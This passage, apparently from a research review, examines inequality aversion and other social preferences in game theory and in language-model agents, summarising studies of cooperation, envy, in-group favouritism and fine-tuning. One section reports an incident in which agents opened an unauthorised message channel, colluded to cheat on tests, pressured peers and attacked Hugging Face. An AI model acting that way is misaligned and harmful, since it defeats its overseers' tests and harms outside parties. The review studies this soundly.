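Subtracting the second from the first gives a(4 − q) − (1 + q), so the player cooperates if

a ≥ (1 + q) / (4 − q)

For an inequality-averse player, the condition is instead 5[qβ − (1 − q)α] ≥ 1 + q. The table compares the weights that the two conditions require.

| Believed chance that the other cooperates | Altruism (a) needed | β needed if α = 0 | β needed if α = 0.5 |
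|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.60 | Impossible |
| 75% | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When an altruist expects its partner to cooperate, it needs stronger altruism to cooperate itself, because defecting against a cooperator is so profitable in this game. Trust has the opposite effect on an inequality-averse player, which can cooperate with a weaker aversion because it feels guilty only about exploiting cooperators. If it also dislikes being behind, its cooperation depends even more on trust.

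The altruism column also qualifies Hashidate's main claim. A player defects if its altruism weight is below 0.25 and cooperates if the weight is above 0.67, regardless of its beliefs. Beliefs affect the choice only between those values, so they can't fully replace altruism.

Hashidate then considers a player who doubts its own beliefs and may guard against error by leaning towards the worst case. In one example, a player initially puts the chance that its partner is altruistic enough to support cooperation at 64%. Under strong doubt, it acts as if the chance were 36%. If this is right, two people with the same altruism and the same best guess about a partner could behave differently because one is more confident in that guess. Hashidate proposes an experiment to test this prediction. The calculation ignores how the partner would respond, so it is only an approximation, as Hashidate acknowledges.

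Beliefs of this kind can also fail to sustain cooperation among inequality-averse players. In another of Hashidate's examples, about 86% of them cooperate because they expect about that many others to do so. But in that example, aversion to being ahead can be as high as 3, whereas Fehr and Schmidt required it to be below 1. If the weights run only from 0 to 1, cooperation breaks down. When everyone expects full cooperation, 75% of players cooperate. When they expect 75% to cooperate, 42% do, and when they expect 42%, almost nobody does. A designer who gives agents a moderate aversion to being ahead may therefore see little benefit unless other agents have good reason to trust them.

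### Does competition remove fair agents?

A disposition that is good for a group may still not last if people copy or buy whichever agents earn the most. An agent with a social preference sometimes gives up payoff that a selfish agent would take, so it earns less and selfish agents gradually replace it. This argument assumes that others treat both agents alike, but they may treat the fair agent better if they can see an agent's disposition.

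To see the difference, suppose A moves first in the prisoner's dilemma and B responds. A is selfish, and B is either selfish or averse enough to being ahead to return cooperation. B's earnings depend on what A knows:

| B's disposition | A can see it | A can't see it but cooperates | A can't see it and defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse to being ahead | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Selfish | 1 | 5 | 1 |

When A can see B's disposition, it cooperates only with the averse type, which then earns three times as much as the selfish type. When A can't see B's disposition, its choice depends on how common the averse type is. Cooperating earns A 3 with an averse partner and nothing with a selfish one, while defecting always earns it 1, so A cooperates if more than a third of partners are averse. But while A cooperates, selfish partners earn 5 and averse ones 3, so the averse type's share of the population falls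 to a third, where A no longer has a reason to cooperate.

Economists have studied this problem in general with models of evolving preferences, in which people choose whatever their preferences favour but the preferences spread according to material payoff. A central result, from *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007), is that evolution leads people to behave as selfish players would when pairs form at random and nobody can see anyone else's preferences. When preferences are visible, evolution usually favours something other than selfishness.

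Dekel and colleagues found that even a rare chance to see an opponent's preferences fully can upset behaviour that would otherwise be stable. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that a signal that reveals almost nothing leaves any strict equilibrium stable, no matter how often players receive it. In a strict equilibrium, each player would lose by switching alone. Occasional reliable inspections may therefore matter more than frequent weak hints. Inspections also have to be hard to fool, since a selfish agent that merely looked fair would earn 5 in the example above.

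Visible preferences can also favour unkind agents. In Chicken, an agent with α above 1/3 and no aversion to being ahead defects whatever its partner does. A selfish partner that knows this gives way, so the agent's dislike of inequality leads to an unequal result in its own favour, 4 to 1. Macé and colleagues make the same point about spite, which training might select because it convinces others that an agent is willing to fight even when fighting harms it. They also consider the risk that other systems will offer worse deals to an AI that seems less spiteful. They expect this effect to be small, partly because others may know too little about what shaped the AI's preferences.

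### When like meets like

Cooperative dispositions can also survive while hidden if agents tend to meet others of their own kind. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences would then resist invasion by any other. Under fairly general conditions, they found that the answer is a mixture of selfishness and a form of morality. If π(x, y) is the material payoff from doing x when the other party does y, the utility is

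(1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

The first part is the player's own payoff. The second is the payoff the player would get if everybody did the same, an idea that Alger and Weibull take from Immanuel Kant. The weight κ, which they call the degree of morality, runs from 0 to 1. Its stable value equals the index of assortativity, which measures how much more likely a player of a rare type is to meet that type than other players are. The index is 0 when pairs form at random and 1 when players meet only their own type.

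In the prisoner's dilemma, a player with this preference values mutual cooperation at 3. It values defecting against a cooperator at 5(1 − κ) + κ = 5 − 4κ, giving weight 1 − κ to the 5 it would get and weight κ to the 1 it would get if everybody defected. If players can't randomize between moves, cooperation is best once κ reaches one half. When players meet purely at random, the stable κ is zero, which is pure selfishness.

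The theory fits the evolution experiments of Wang and colleagues, in which individual selection favoured cooperative reward networks when cooperative agents met one another but not when groups formed at random. However, the theory gives little support to inequality aversion itself, because the preference that survives selection involves no comparison of payoffs. That preference also survives only to the extent that similar agents keep meeting one another.

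### A model of people choosing AI systems

Fernandes, Santos and Lopes (2019), in *Norms for Beneficial A.I*, applied the argument about competition to AI. Their model has 500 simulated people who play randomly generated games in pairs. Anyone who adopts an AI system lets it play for them. The system has access to the true payoffs and can predict what a human opponent will do, while people without one see distorted payoffs. People tend to imitate others who are doing better, but they can adopt a system only if their earnings cover its price.

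The available systems include a selfish one, which maximizes its user's payoff, and a utilitarian one, which maximizes the sum of both players' payoffs. A third, "human conscious" system tracks how its human opponents have done compared with how they would have done against another human. If they have done worse, it favours them in the next game. Otherwise, it chooses the move with the highest total payoff from those that benefit its user.

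| Situation | Average payoff without AI | Average payoff with AI | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | 149 | – | 0.17 |
| All types compete; 54% adopt selfish AI | −104 | 370 | 0.88 |
| Only human-conscious AI is allowed; 40% adopt it | 172 | 168 | 0.15 |
| Everyone has utilitarian AI | – | 378 | 0.08 |

When all the systems competed, the selfish one won. Early adopters gained so much at other people's expense that the rest could no longer afford to adopt one. Even the winners ended up with slightly less than they would have had in a world of utilitarian systems, but that world is unstable because people without a utilitarian system can exploit those who have one, which gives users a reason to abandon it.

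The human-conscious system left both groups better off than they would have been without AI, but only when no other type was available. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that reaching this outcome would require regulation.

Much of the harm in the unregulated case came from the price of AI. When AI was free, everybody adopted it, mostly in its selfish form. Inequality fell slightly below its level without AI, and the average payoff was about 150, almost the same as without it. Selfish systems then did little damage, but utilitarian ones could have produced much larger gains.

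Fernandes and colleagues did not include an inequality-averse system. The human-conscious system is the closest, although it compares people's outcomes with what they would have been without AI rather than with its own user's outcomes. A system averse to being ahead would probably face the same problem as the utilitarian one, because it would give up some of its user's winnings and people in the model imitate whoever earns more. The model leaves out most of what might protect such a system, including reputations, repeated dealings with the same partner, and the option to refuse to deal with selfish systems.

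## What dispositions language-model agents have, and whether training can change them

In most of the experiments so far, a designer or simulated evolution set how much an agent cared about others. Nobody sets this for a language model. The model first learns to predict enormous amounts of human text, which expresses both generosity and spite. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on selected examples or rewarding it for answers that score well. Any social preference that results is a by-product, so researchers have to infer it from the model's choices.

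### Inferring a preference from choices

The usual method is to give the model the instructions from an economics experiment and ask for a number. For the ultimatum game, the prompts in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) ask a responder for the smallest part of $100 that it would accept. If the answer is a share s′ of the total, the Fehr–Schmidt formula gives

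α = s′ / (1 − 2s′)

A model that demands $30 therefore has an α of 0.75, while one that would accept $1 has an α of about 0.01.

The aversion to being ahead, β, is harder to measure. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates it from the average offer a model makes as proposer. But a proposer may make a generous offer only because it expects the other player to refuse anything less. The dictator game removes this motive, and changing the price of giving can narrow down β. In the ordinary game, a dictator gives only if β is above 0.5. In a version where the other player receives $4 for every dollar given up, a dictator who starts with $100 and has a β above 0.2 gives $20, leaving both players with $80. A model that gives in the second version but not in the first has a β between 0.2 and 0.5.

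Models do not always answer the same question in the same way, so researchers often assume that better options are only more likely:

probability of an option = exp(U/λ) / sum of exp(U/λ) over all the options

Here U is the option's utility and λ measures how random the model's choices are. Given two options worth 3 and 2, a model picks the better one 73% of the time if λ is 1 and 99% of the time if λ is 0.2. A computer then searches for the values of α, β and λ that make the observed choices most probable.

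This method can make poor planning look like selfishness. A model that contributes little to a shared fund may give little weight to its partner's payoff, or it may have failed to consider later rounds. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimated a model's preferences and the limits of its decision-making together. They assumed that a model values its own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between them and the effect on the environment. They also allowed for the possibility that it discounts the future, looks only one step ahead, repeats its last move or answers at random. They told the model its partner's rule so that they did not have to guess what it expected the partner to do.

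Abels and colleagues tested three models from 2026 (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) in 500 versions each of three social dilemmas, including one about a shared resource that could collapse. They also gave the models 15 sets of simpler choices, most of them standard tests from economics. Preferences estimated from these simpler choices did not consistently predict what the models did in the dilemmas, so a model that shares evenly in a dictator game may still overuse a shared resource. Estimates from one dilemma had some predictive value in the others. However, the formula used to estimate preferences has only one weight for the gap in payoffs, so it cannot distinguish aversion to being ahead from aversion to being behind.

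### Memorised games, wording and personas

Language models have probably been trained on many descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game, including reports of how people usually play them, and their answers may reproduce that material. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), for example, tested models on dictator games that Charness and Rabin had published in 2002. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, cites Barrie and Törnberg's broader argument that researchers cannot distinguish social behaviour that emerges among models from leakage of their training data. Varying the payoffs is a partial safeguard, because a model with a real preference should respond to the change, while one repeating a familiar answer may not. It remains unclear how much memorisation has affected most published results.

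Small changes in wording can also change agents' apparent preferences. In one of Chen's experiments, agents divided ten points between a member of their own group and a member of another. When the prompt told the agents that they would "receive nothing either way", more than half of the divisions gave all ten points to one side. When Chen deleted that sentence, the proportion fell to 25%, although the payoffs were the same. Measured attitudes to risk also shifted with the prompt in Buchanan and Foster's *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), although the twelve models tested avoided options that were worse in every respect.

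In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, models without a persona chose quite differently from people. Models prompted to be inequity-averse mostly chose the smallest gap in payoffs, and those prompted to be self-interested maximised their own payoff. Results with a persona show how well a model follows a role rather than what it does by default, so *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) varies both the persona and the answer format around a fixed baseline.

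Abels and colleagues wrote 24 personas with different priorities, including some that disliked inequality and some that sought it. The models' choices in the dilemmas broadly followed these instructions, although the effect varied with the model, the game and the priority. People who deploy agents normally give them instructions, so an agent's default disposition may matter less than the instructions it gets about other people.

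### Cooperation in older and newer models

Models from 2024 tended to look generous. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reports that the models it tested had a higher β and a lower α than people. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model played trust games, ultimatum games, and prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first and the other responds. In each game, it stated what it would do in either role and what it expected of others. The table compares its averages over 50 sessions with those of 112 people in an earlier experiment. The last two rows draw on all three games.

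| | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates when moving first** | 30% | 97% |
| **Returns cooperation** | 31% | 98% |
| **Cooperates after a defection** | 6% | 2% |
| **Expected share of others who return cooperation** | 28% | 67% |
| **Estimated α** | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| **Estimated β** | 0.24 | 0.61 |

Taken literally, these weights describe an agent that dislikes being ahead and hardly minds being behind. But GPT-4o responded very little to the payoffs. As the payoffs changed, the share of people who returned cooperation ranged from 15 to 50%, while GPT-4o always did so at least 90% of the time. Lu and colleagues suggest that it may have followed a fixed rule to cooperate whenever possible, and they treat the weights as a summary of its behaviour rather than as its actual preferences. The weights also don't explain why GPT-4o refused 46% of the most unequal ultimatum offers. Accepting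 would have given it 15 and the proposer 85, while refusing gave each of them 10. With an α of 0.04, accepting is worth about 12, so an agent with these weights would have accepted.

The wording of the instructions mattered here too. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the exact instructions that the human subjects had received, it kept cooperating even after the other player defected.

On the same tasks, cooperation fell almost to zero with OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, although both still accepted ultimatum offers. These are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested models in three games about giving and three about paying to punish others. Tewolde and colleagues summarise this work as finding that training models to reason makes them less cooperative and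 more likely to free ride.

Reasoning cannot fully explain why models defect. *CoopEval*, by Tewolde and colleagues, tested six models, and all of them defected in one-shot dilemmas whether or not they used reasoning. But the models were told to pursue selfish goals, so their defection is weak evidence of a selfish disposition and may only show that they followed instructions competently.

When Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules so that cooperating could benefit the cooperator, the models usually gave self-interest as at least part of the reason for their choices. Repeated play with the same partner increased cooperation, but cooperation dropped sharply when partners changed from round to round, even though the models could see each new partner's record. The researchers also simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common. This increased cooperation under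 the new rules, whereas it favours defectors in an ordinary one-shot dilemma.

### Envy and fairness under competition

Generosity in simple games does not rule out a wish to stay ahead of a rival. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, tested eight models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, in pairs. Each model chose among four options that gave points to itself and to another model. It then learned whether it was ahead or behind, and finally what the other had supposedly chosen, and could change its answer each time. One set of options was:

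| Option | Points for the model | Points for the other | Fehr–Schmidt utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 7 | 5 − 2α |
| **B** | 4 | 1 | 4 − 3β |
| **C** | 2 | −2 | 2 − 4β |
| **D** | −1 | −6 | −1 − 5β |

A selfish agent chooses A. An agent with β = 0 chooses B if its α is above 0.5, giving up one point to avoid being behind. No inequality-averse agent chooses C or D, since both give it fewer points and a larger lead than B does. Choosing either suggests a desire to win or to retaliate.

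Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick switched from moderate choices to giving up points to hurt the other model. In another version of the game, Alibaba's Qwen 3 30B gave up four points to lower its opponent's score after an aggressive move.

The interpretation of these choices is less reliable than the choices themselves. In one version, option A gave the model 5 points and the other player 7, while option B gave them 4 and 2. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe Mistral Small's preference for B as cooperative, but describe the same choice by Claude and DeepSeek as a way of staying ahead. Their measure of self-interest also increases when a model gives up more of its own points, when it should decrease. The prompts included the current leader and a statement that the model was being evaluated, so the study shows mainly that a competitive setting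 can bring out such behaviour. The models also rated themselves as highly envious on psychological questionnaires, but Ramamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have described emotions they do not have.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) studied Google's Gemini Pro in a game where firms decide how much to produce. Each firm earns its output times the difference between a valuation and the total output. With two firms and a valuation of 15, selfish play leads each to produce 5 and earn 25. If both produce 3.75, each earns about 28. In one run, two Gemini agents started at 5 and reached 3.75 by the fifth round, although they could not talk to each other.

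To describe this behaviour, Yao and colleagues assumed that each agent tries to maximise

own profit + θ · others' estimated profits − (γ/2) · sum of (own output − other's output)²

θ, calculated from each choice of output, is the weight an agent seems to place on the other's profit relative to its own. When one agent cut its output to 4 while the other stayed at 5, its θ was 0.4. Once both produced 3.75, θ was 1 for each, as if each agent valued the other's profit as much as its own.

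Yao and colleagues call γ a measure of inequity aversion, but it penalises differences in output rather than in profit. If two firms with valuations of 15 and 12 both produce 3, they earn 27 and 18, but the formula applies no penalty. The evidence for γ is also weak. When the researchers made one agent overproduce, the other raised its output from 3.75 to 5, which they interpret as punishment with γ = 1. But 5 is also the normal selfish output, so the agent may just have stopped cooperating.

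When the firms' valuations were similar, the agents produced similar amounts, even if a firm could have earned more by producing a different amount. When the valuations differed enough, the agents switched abruptly to selfish play. Yao and colleagues attribute the switch to a limit on how much profit an agent will give up to match the other, but do not say what the limit is. If the same switch happens in other settings, tests between equal parties would overestimate how fairly agents treat weaker parties.

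The agents also became more selfish as the game approached its end. In one run, θ fell to 0.6 in round 9 and to zero in the final round. A real preference for fairness should not disappear when the other party can no longer retaliate, so much of the cooperation was probably strategic. Prompts also influenced cooperation. Agents told to consider only the current round played selfishly. In a related game about sharing a resource, the prompt explained how lower bids would benefit everyone and advised agents to match cooperation and punish exploitation.

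### Favouring one's own group

Chen's study from October 2026 suggests that how a model treats others can depend heavily on what it has seen them do. Chen put eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names and had them divide points for ten rounds, always between one member of their own group and one member of the other. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions, with or without a record of those rounds. Favouritism is the number of points an agent gave its own group's member minus the number it gave the other group's.

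Earlier studies had made giving free, since agents could not keep any points. Chen compared this with a version where they could. These are the results for five of the 18 models:

| Model | Effect of group names, giving is free | Effect of group names, giving is costly | Added effect of shared history, giving is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
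| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Group names alone had a large effect on many models only when the models didn't lose points by playing favourites. When they did lose points, the record of earlier rounds mattered more, and agents also favoured strangers with the same group name. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 divided points almost equally in both versions.

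To find out why history mattered, Chen replaced the real records with invented ones. Agents showed almost no favouritism after reading that their group had treated everyone equally, and favoured the other side after reading that their group had done so. This happened in all 15 OpenAI models, including Astra, which had divided points equally in 590 of 592 earlier replies. Astra had therefore been even-handed partly because the history it read showed no strong favouritism. When an individual's record conflicted with the group's, the eleven larger models relied on the individual's record and the four smallest relied on the group's.

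A record of past giving also made most models more generous overall. Agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points without a record, but with one, all except Astra and the smallest model kept no more than 2.8. A fixed weight on others' payoffs cannot explain this change, which looks more like following a norm.

Chen's results depend somewhat on wording. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini, but nine stronger models still showed favouritism based on history under all four versions of the prompt.

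### Agents that gave up their own chances

An incident in July 2026 provides evidence from outside laboratory games. OpenAI was testing agents on separate cybersecurity tasks when the agents found an unintended way to exchange messages. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent internal model. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents joined the exchange and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

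The agents were looking for a general way to cheat on the tests. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of completing a task but might give the others useful information. METR reports that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". This cooperation benefited other agents at the expense of the company they attacked.

How much these agents gave up by helping is uncertain. An agent with no chance of success sacrifices nothing, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete. Some believed they had already disqualified themselves. Other agents, acting as recruiters, looked for those with little of their working budget left and sometimes pressed them hard, telling one that it faced "NO scoring value loss". METR also relied on AI systems, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse much of the enormous record.

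i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (November 2026) reported three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. Training may have made the agents so agreeable that they gave in to pressure, they may have learned self-sacrifice from human writing, or developers may have trained them together and rewarded them for the group's results.

The LessWrong forum post *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* argues for group rewards. Suppose five agents each have a 10% chance of solving their task, and one can give up its own chance to raise the others' to 30%. If each agent receives a reward of 1 only for its own success, helping reduces the helper's expected reward from 0.1 to zero. If every agent receives the sum of all five rewards, helping raises it from 0.5 to 1.2. Agents that learned to help with shared rewards might continue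 to do so in a test without them.

The post quotes OpenAI as saying that it trains agents to work together and believes that their unauthorised collaboration began as a generalisation from that training. OpenAI plausibly used group rewards in this training, but the quote does not confirm it. It had used such rewards before, for agents that played the video game Dota 2. A setting called "team spirit", which ranged from 0 to 1, determined how much weight each agent gave to the team's average reward compared with its own.

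A comment on the post offers another explanation, that agents that learn to carry out assignments from a coordinating agent may follow similar instructions from strangers, even when this lowers their own score. If so, an agent's willingness to sacrifice should depend on how strongly others ask, whereas under group rewards it should depend on how much the group stands to gain. METR's report contains examples that fit each explanation. Some agents gave in to recruiters, while others started risky experiments on their own initiative to help the group. One agent that still had a chance of success weighed the group's benefit against its own risk and withdrew.

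### Training in a chosen disposition

If training can produce social dispositions by accident, developers might also be able to choose them. Tennant and colleagues had earlier given moral rewards to simple learning agents, and they then fine-tuned language models in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025). Lu and colleagues built on that work using utility functions from economics.

They first tried telling GPT-4o in its instructions that it was either self-interested or moral. It cooperated often in both cases, and its choices still did not follow the payoffs as either preference would require. Abels and colleagues had more success with personas, but they used newer models and described the priorities in more detail.

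Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o, one to be purely selfish and the other to have the moral preference that Alger and Weibull derived from evolution. This preference gives a weight κ, here set to 0.5, to what would happen if everybody acted the same way. Each copy learned from 400 worked examples, all prisoner's dilemmas in which the players move in turn. Each example contained the payoffs, a calculation of the best choice under that copy's preference, and an explanation of the answer. In most examples, other preferences such as altruism or inequality aversion would have led to a different choice.

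After training, the researchers estimated the weights again from all three kinds of game:

| Weight | Original GPT-4o | Selfish copy (target) | Moral copy (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aversion to being behind, α** | 0.04 | −0.03 (0) | −0.01 (0) |
| **Aversion to being ahead, β** | 0.61 | 0.22 (0) | 0.44 (0) |
| **Morality, κ** | 0.05 | 0.17 (0) | 0.41 (0.5) |

Both copies kept part of the original model's aversion to being ahead. The moral copy's κ came close to its target, but the selfish copy's moved in the wrong direction. Lu and colleagues suggest that κ is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to behave as it does, or that 400 examples were too few.

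In the kind of game used for training, the selfish copy never cooperated as second mover, as intended. But it always cooperated when moving first, even in a version where its stated beliefs implied that cooperating would earn it about 28 and defecting about 50. The moral copy returned cooperation 89% of the time on average, but only 32% in the version with the greatest temptation to defect. That exception fits its intended preference, because in that version everyone would average 50 if they all cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, compared with 45 from mutual cooperation.

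Training also changed behaviour in the other two games, but not always in the intended direction. In the trust game, one player can invest money with another, who decides whether to return some of it. A selfish player would keep everything, but the selfish copy returned money 55% of the time, compared with 95% for the original model. In the ultimatum game, both copies should have accepted any offer that left them better off than refusing. The selfish copy accepted 56% of unequal offers and the moral copy 49%, compared with 92% for the original. Both copies almost always refused when accepting would have given them 15 instead of 10.

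Lu and colleagues also tested the copies on tasks less like the training games. In dilemmas about driverless cars, both favoured saving more lives. The selfish copy became less willing to buy such a car when its own family would be at risk, while the moral copy's answers stayed the same. In a simulated market with two sellers, the original GPT-4o set near-monopoly prices when prompts encouraged collusion. The selfish copy charged less, and the moral copy charged the least, though still more than the normal competitive price. When prompts encouraged competition, the selfish copy charged the competitive price and the moral copy went well below it. Fine-tuning also improved results on tests of social bias and resistance to misuse, with little effect on factual accuracy.

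These tests are closer to real decisions than a prisoner's dilemma is, but they are still hypothetical choices and simulated trades. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was also unusually generous before training. Newer models that already defect in one-shot games might respond differently to the same training.

Buchanan and Foster also used fine-tuning to give a model a chosen attitude to risk, although this does not involve concern for others. To train inequality aversion by Lu and colleagues' method, a developer would choose α and β, calculate the best decisions and use them as examples. Prisoner's dilemmas in which the players move in turn would cover only β, because even a selfish second mover defects against a defector, so α never changes the best choice. Ultimatum games would cover α, since it determines which offers the responder should refuse.

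## AI assistants that act for one user: the gap and the arguments about filling it

A developer could train an assistant to dislike inequality, but unlike the agents in Cleanup and Harvest, an assistant acts for a principal (a person or organisation). If it pays a seller more than it needed to, the money comes from its user. Assistants are starting to handle users' money. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) described a Wallet in ChatGPT, where users can add a card so that an agent can make purchases they approve.

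### When every assistant is loyal to its user

In 2024, Hughes, who led the 2018 experiments on inequality aversion, and three co-authors described the resulting problem. In their example, Rita and Robert are meeting for dinner and have each asked an assistant to find a restaurant. Rita loves Japanese food and Robert prefers Italian, but the town may have only two restaurants, one serving sushi and the other pizza. Suppose each of them values dinner at the preferred restaurant at 2, dinner at the other at 1, and no dinner together at 0. Rita's payoff comes first in each cell.

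| | Robert's assistant insists on sushi | Robert's assistant insists on pizza |
|---|---|---|
| **Rita's assistant insists on sushi** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Rita's assistant insists on pizza** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If each assistant holds out for its own user's favourite, Rita and Robert don't eat together, even though neither assistant has malfunctioned. The assistants could toss a coin or agree to take turns. But first they would have to understand what both people want and decide how much to reveal, since Rita may not want Robert to know her preference. They would also need a way to make promises the other can rely on.

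Inequality aversion does little to help the assistants choose a restaurant for a single dinner, because the gap between Rita's and Robert's payoffs is 1 at either restaurant. If Robert's assistant has an aversion to being behind (α) above 1, it would even rather cancel than accept sushi. The preference is more useful over several dinners. After one evening of sushi, Rita leads by 2 to 1. A second would bring the totals to 4 and 2, while pizza would bring them to 3 each. If Rita's assistant compares these totals and has an aversion to being ahead (β) above 0.5, it will choose pizza.

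A faster assistant could decide the outcome by booking first. Once Rita's assistant has made a sushi booking that it can't cancel, the best option for Robert's assistant is to accept. Hughes and co-authors compare this to a game of Chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car, forcing the other to swerve. They argue that the most successful assistants, from their users' point of view, will be those that commit fastest and most firmly. Robert may also come to trust Rita less without realising that an assistant was responsible.

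People with weaker assistants could lose out when assistants bargain. If Rita's and Robert's assistants are dividing a sum of money and only Rita's can make a binding final offer, they are playing the ultimatum game, and a selfish assistant would accept even a tiny share on Robert's behalf. An aversion to being behind would protect Robert, but if Rita's assistant underestimates that aversion and offers too little, both users get nothing.

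Richer people may be able to buy better assistants, which would make such losses fall mostly on the poor. But billionaires and people on average wages typically use the same search engines, and the same might become true of assistants.

Loyal assistants can also undermine things that a whole community pays for. An assistant might sensibly advise its user to watch a neighbourhood fireworks show from the street instead of buying a ticket, but if everyone follows that advice, there may be no show next year. People often pay anyway because of social norms or concern for their reputation, but an assistant that considers only what its user wants lacks these restraints.

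Testing assistants one at a time would not reveal these problems. The Centre for Human Progress's *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) makes the same point in describing a project by the psychologist Sydney Levine and the economic psychologist Michael Muthukrishna. Traffic jams, bank runs and depleted fisheries also arise among people acting in good faith. Levine and Muthukrishna plan to test agents in more lifelike simulations, including some in which the agents' users have conflicting interests, such as a buyer and a seller. The Centre describes research on large numbers of such agents as "still young".

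The 2024 analysis discusses inequality mainly as a question of who gets access to good assistants, and whether their users will start to favour one another over everybody else. It does not propose inequality aversion for assistants. Its suggested remedies are giving assistants social norms that carry over to new situations, monitoring their effects on society (including on people who don't use them), and possibly letting regulators force a developer to withdraw a release.

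### What developers' published rules require

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Askell and Carlsmith largely wrote, describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It distinguishes Claude's principals, on whose behalf Claude acts, from other people whose interests Claude should give some weight. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users of those products.

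Negotiation is one of its examples. Anthropic wants Claude to be "honest and considerate toward the other party" but not to represent that party's interests. The other side may be an AI agent, possibly another copy of Claude working for somebody else. Claude should be courteous to such an agent if it is courteous too, and may treat it with suspicion if it shows ill intent. This is a mild form of reciprocity, but it concerns manners and trust, not how the two sides divide the gains.

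Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, even with a white lie, although it may keep information to itself. When buying a car for Rita, it could decline to reveal the most she would pay, but it could not invent a lower figure. One reason they give is that Claude interacts with so many people that it is in "an unusually repeated game", where a lie that seems harmless in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

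These rules restrict how Claude may gain an advantage for its user more than how large the advantage may be.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) states that an assistant "may only pursue goals entailed by applicable instructions", which come from the Model Spec, OpenAI, developers and users. The assistant must not adopt other goals, such as earning revenue for OpenAI, preserving itself or enforcing morality. An aversion to inequality that came from training, without any of these instructions calling for it, would break this rule. OpenAI could allow it only by adding it to the Model Spec.

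The assistant should still consider other people. It should not help users cause serious harm, and when two approaches would both work, it should favour the one that disrupts users and non-users less. When an instruction is unclear, it should also consider what third parties would plausibly want. Unless evidence suggests otherwise, it should assume that the user has a weak preference for kindness and for the flourishing of humanity, but this assumption can't override what the user asks for.

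OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the updates of December 2025 and August 2026 mainly concerned teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and clarity about what the assistant can do. The notes list no changes to how an assistant should treat the other side in a deal.

No major developer appears to have reported training an assistant to dislike gaps between its user's gains and other people's. But earlier experiments suggest that assistants may have picked up such a preference by accident, and both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as intended.

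### How people react to AI partners

People's dislike of inequality extends to machines. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) had people play a game with an AI agent, in which the two caught moving targets of different values and tried to earn the highest possible team score. Of the five agents, Ignorant planned its route as if the human weren't there. The other four were more considerate. Omit avoided targets the human was already chasing, Divide kept to a different area, Delay imitated human limitations, and Bottom-Feeder took targets the human was unlikely to want.

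Each participant played with two of the agents and chose a favourite, once with at most five targets on the screen and once with at most 15. The Ignorant agent itself scored the most points, but people scored the fewest when they played with it. With few targets, its teams did best, just ahead of Omit's. With many targets, Omit's teams had a slight lead that was not statistically significant. Yet people chose Ignorant in only 20% of comparisons with few targets and 23% with many, while they chose Omit in 65% and 62%.

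Mayer and colleagues then looked for what predicted these choices. People preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own, and a gap mattered less when the human was ahead. The evidence for this effect was moderate with few targets and very strong with many. Neither the human's score nor the agent's had a noteworthy effect by itself. When targets were scarce, people also disliked agents that took the ones they were chasing.

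The score gap may partly be a proxy for poor teamwork. An agent that ignores its partner gets far ahead and is also unpleasant to play with, and most participants explained their choices in terms of teamwork. The results also concern an AI partner in a shared task. They suggest that people dislike falling behind an AI, but give no reason to think people would want their own assistant to make concessions to a stranger.

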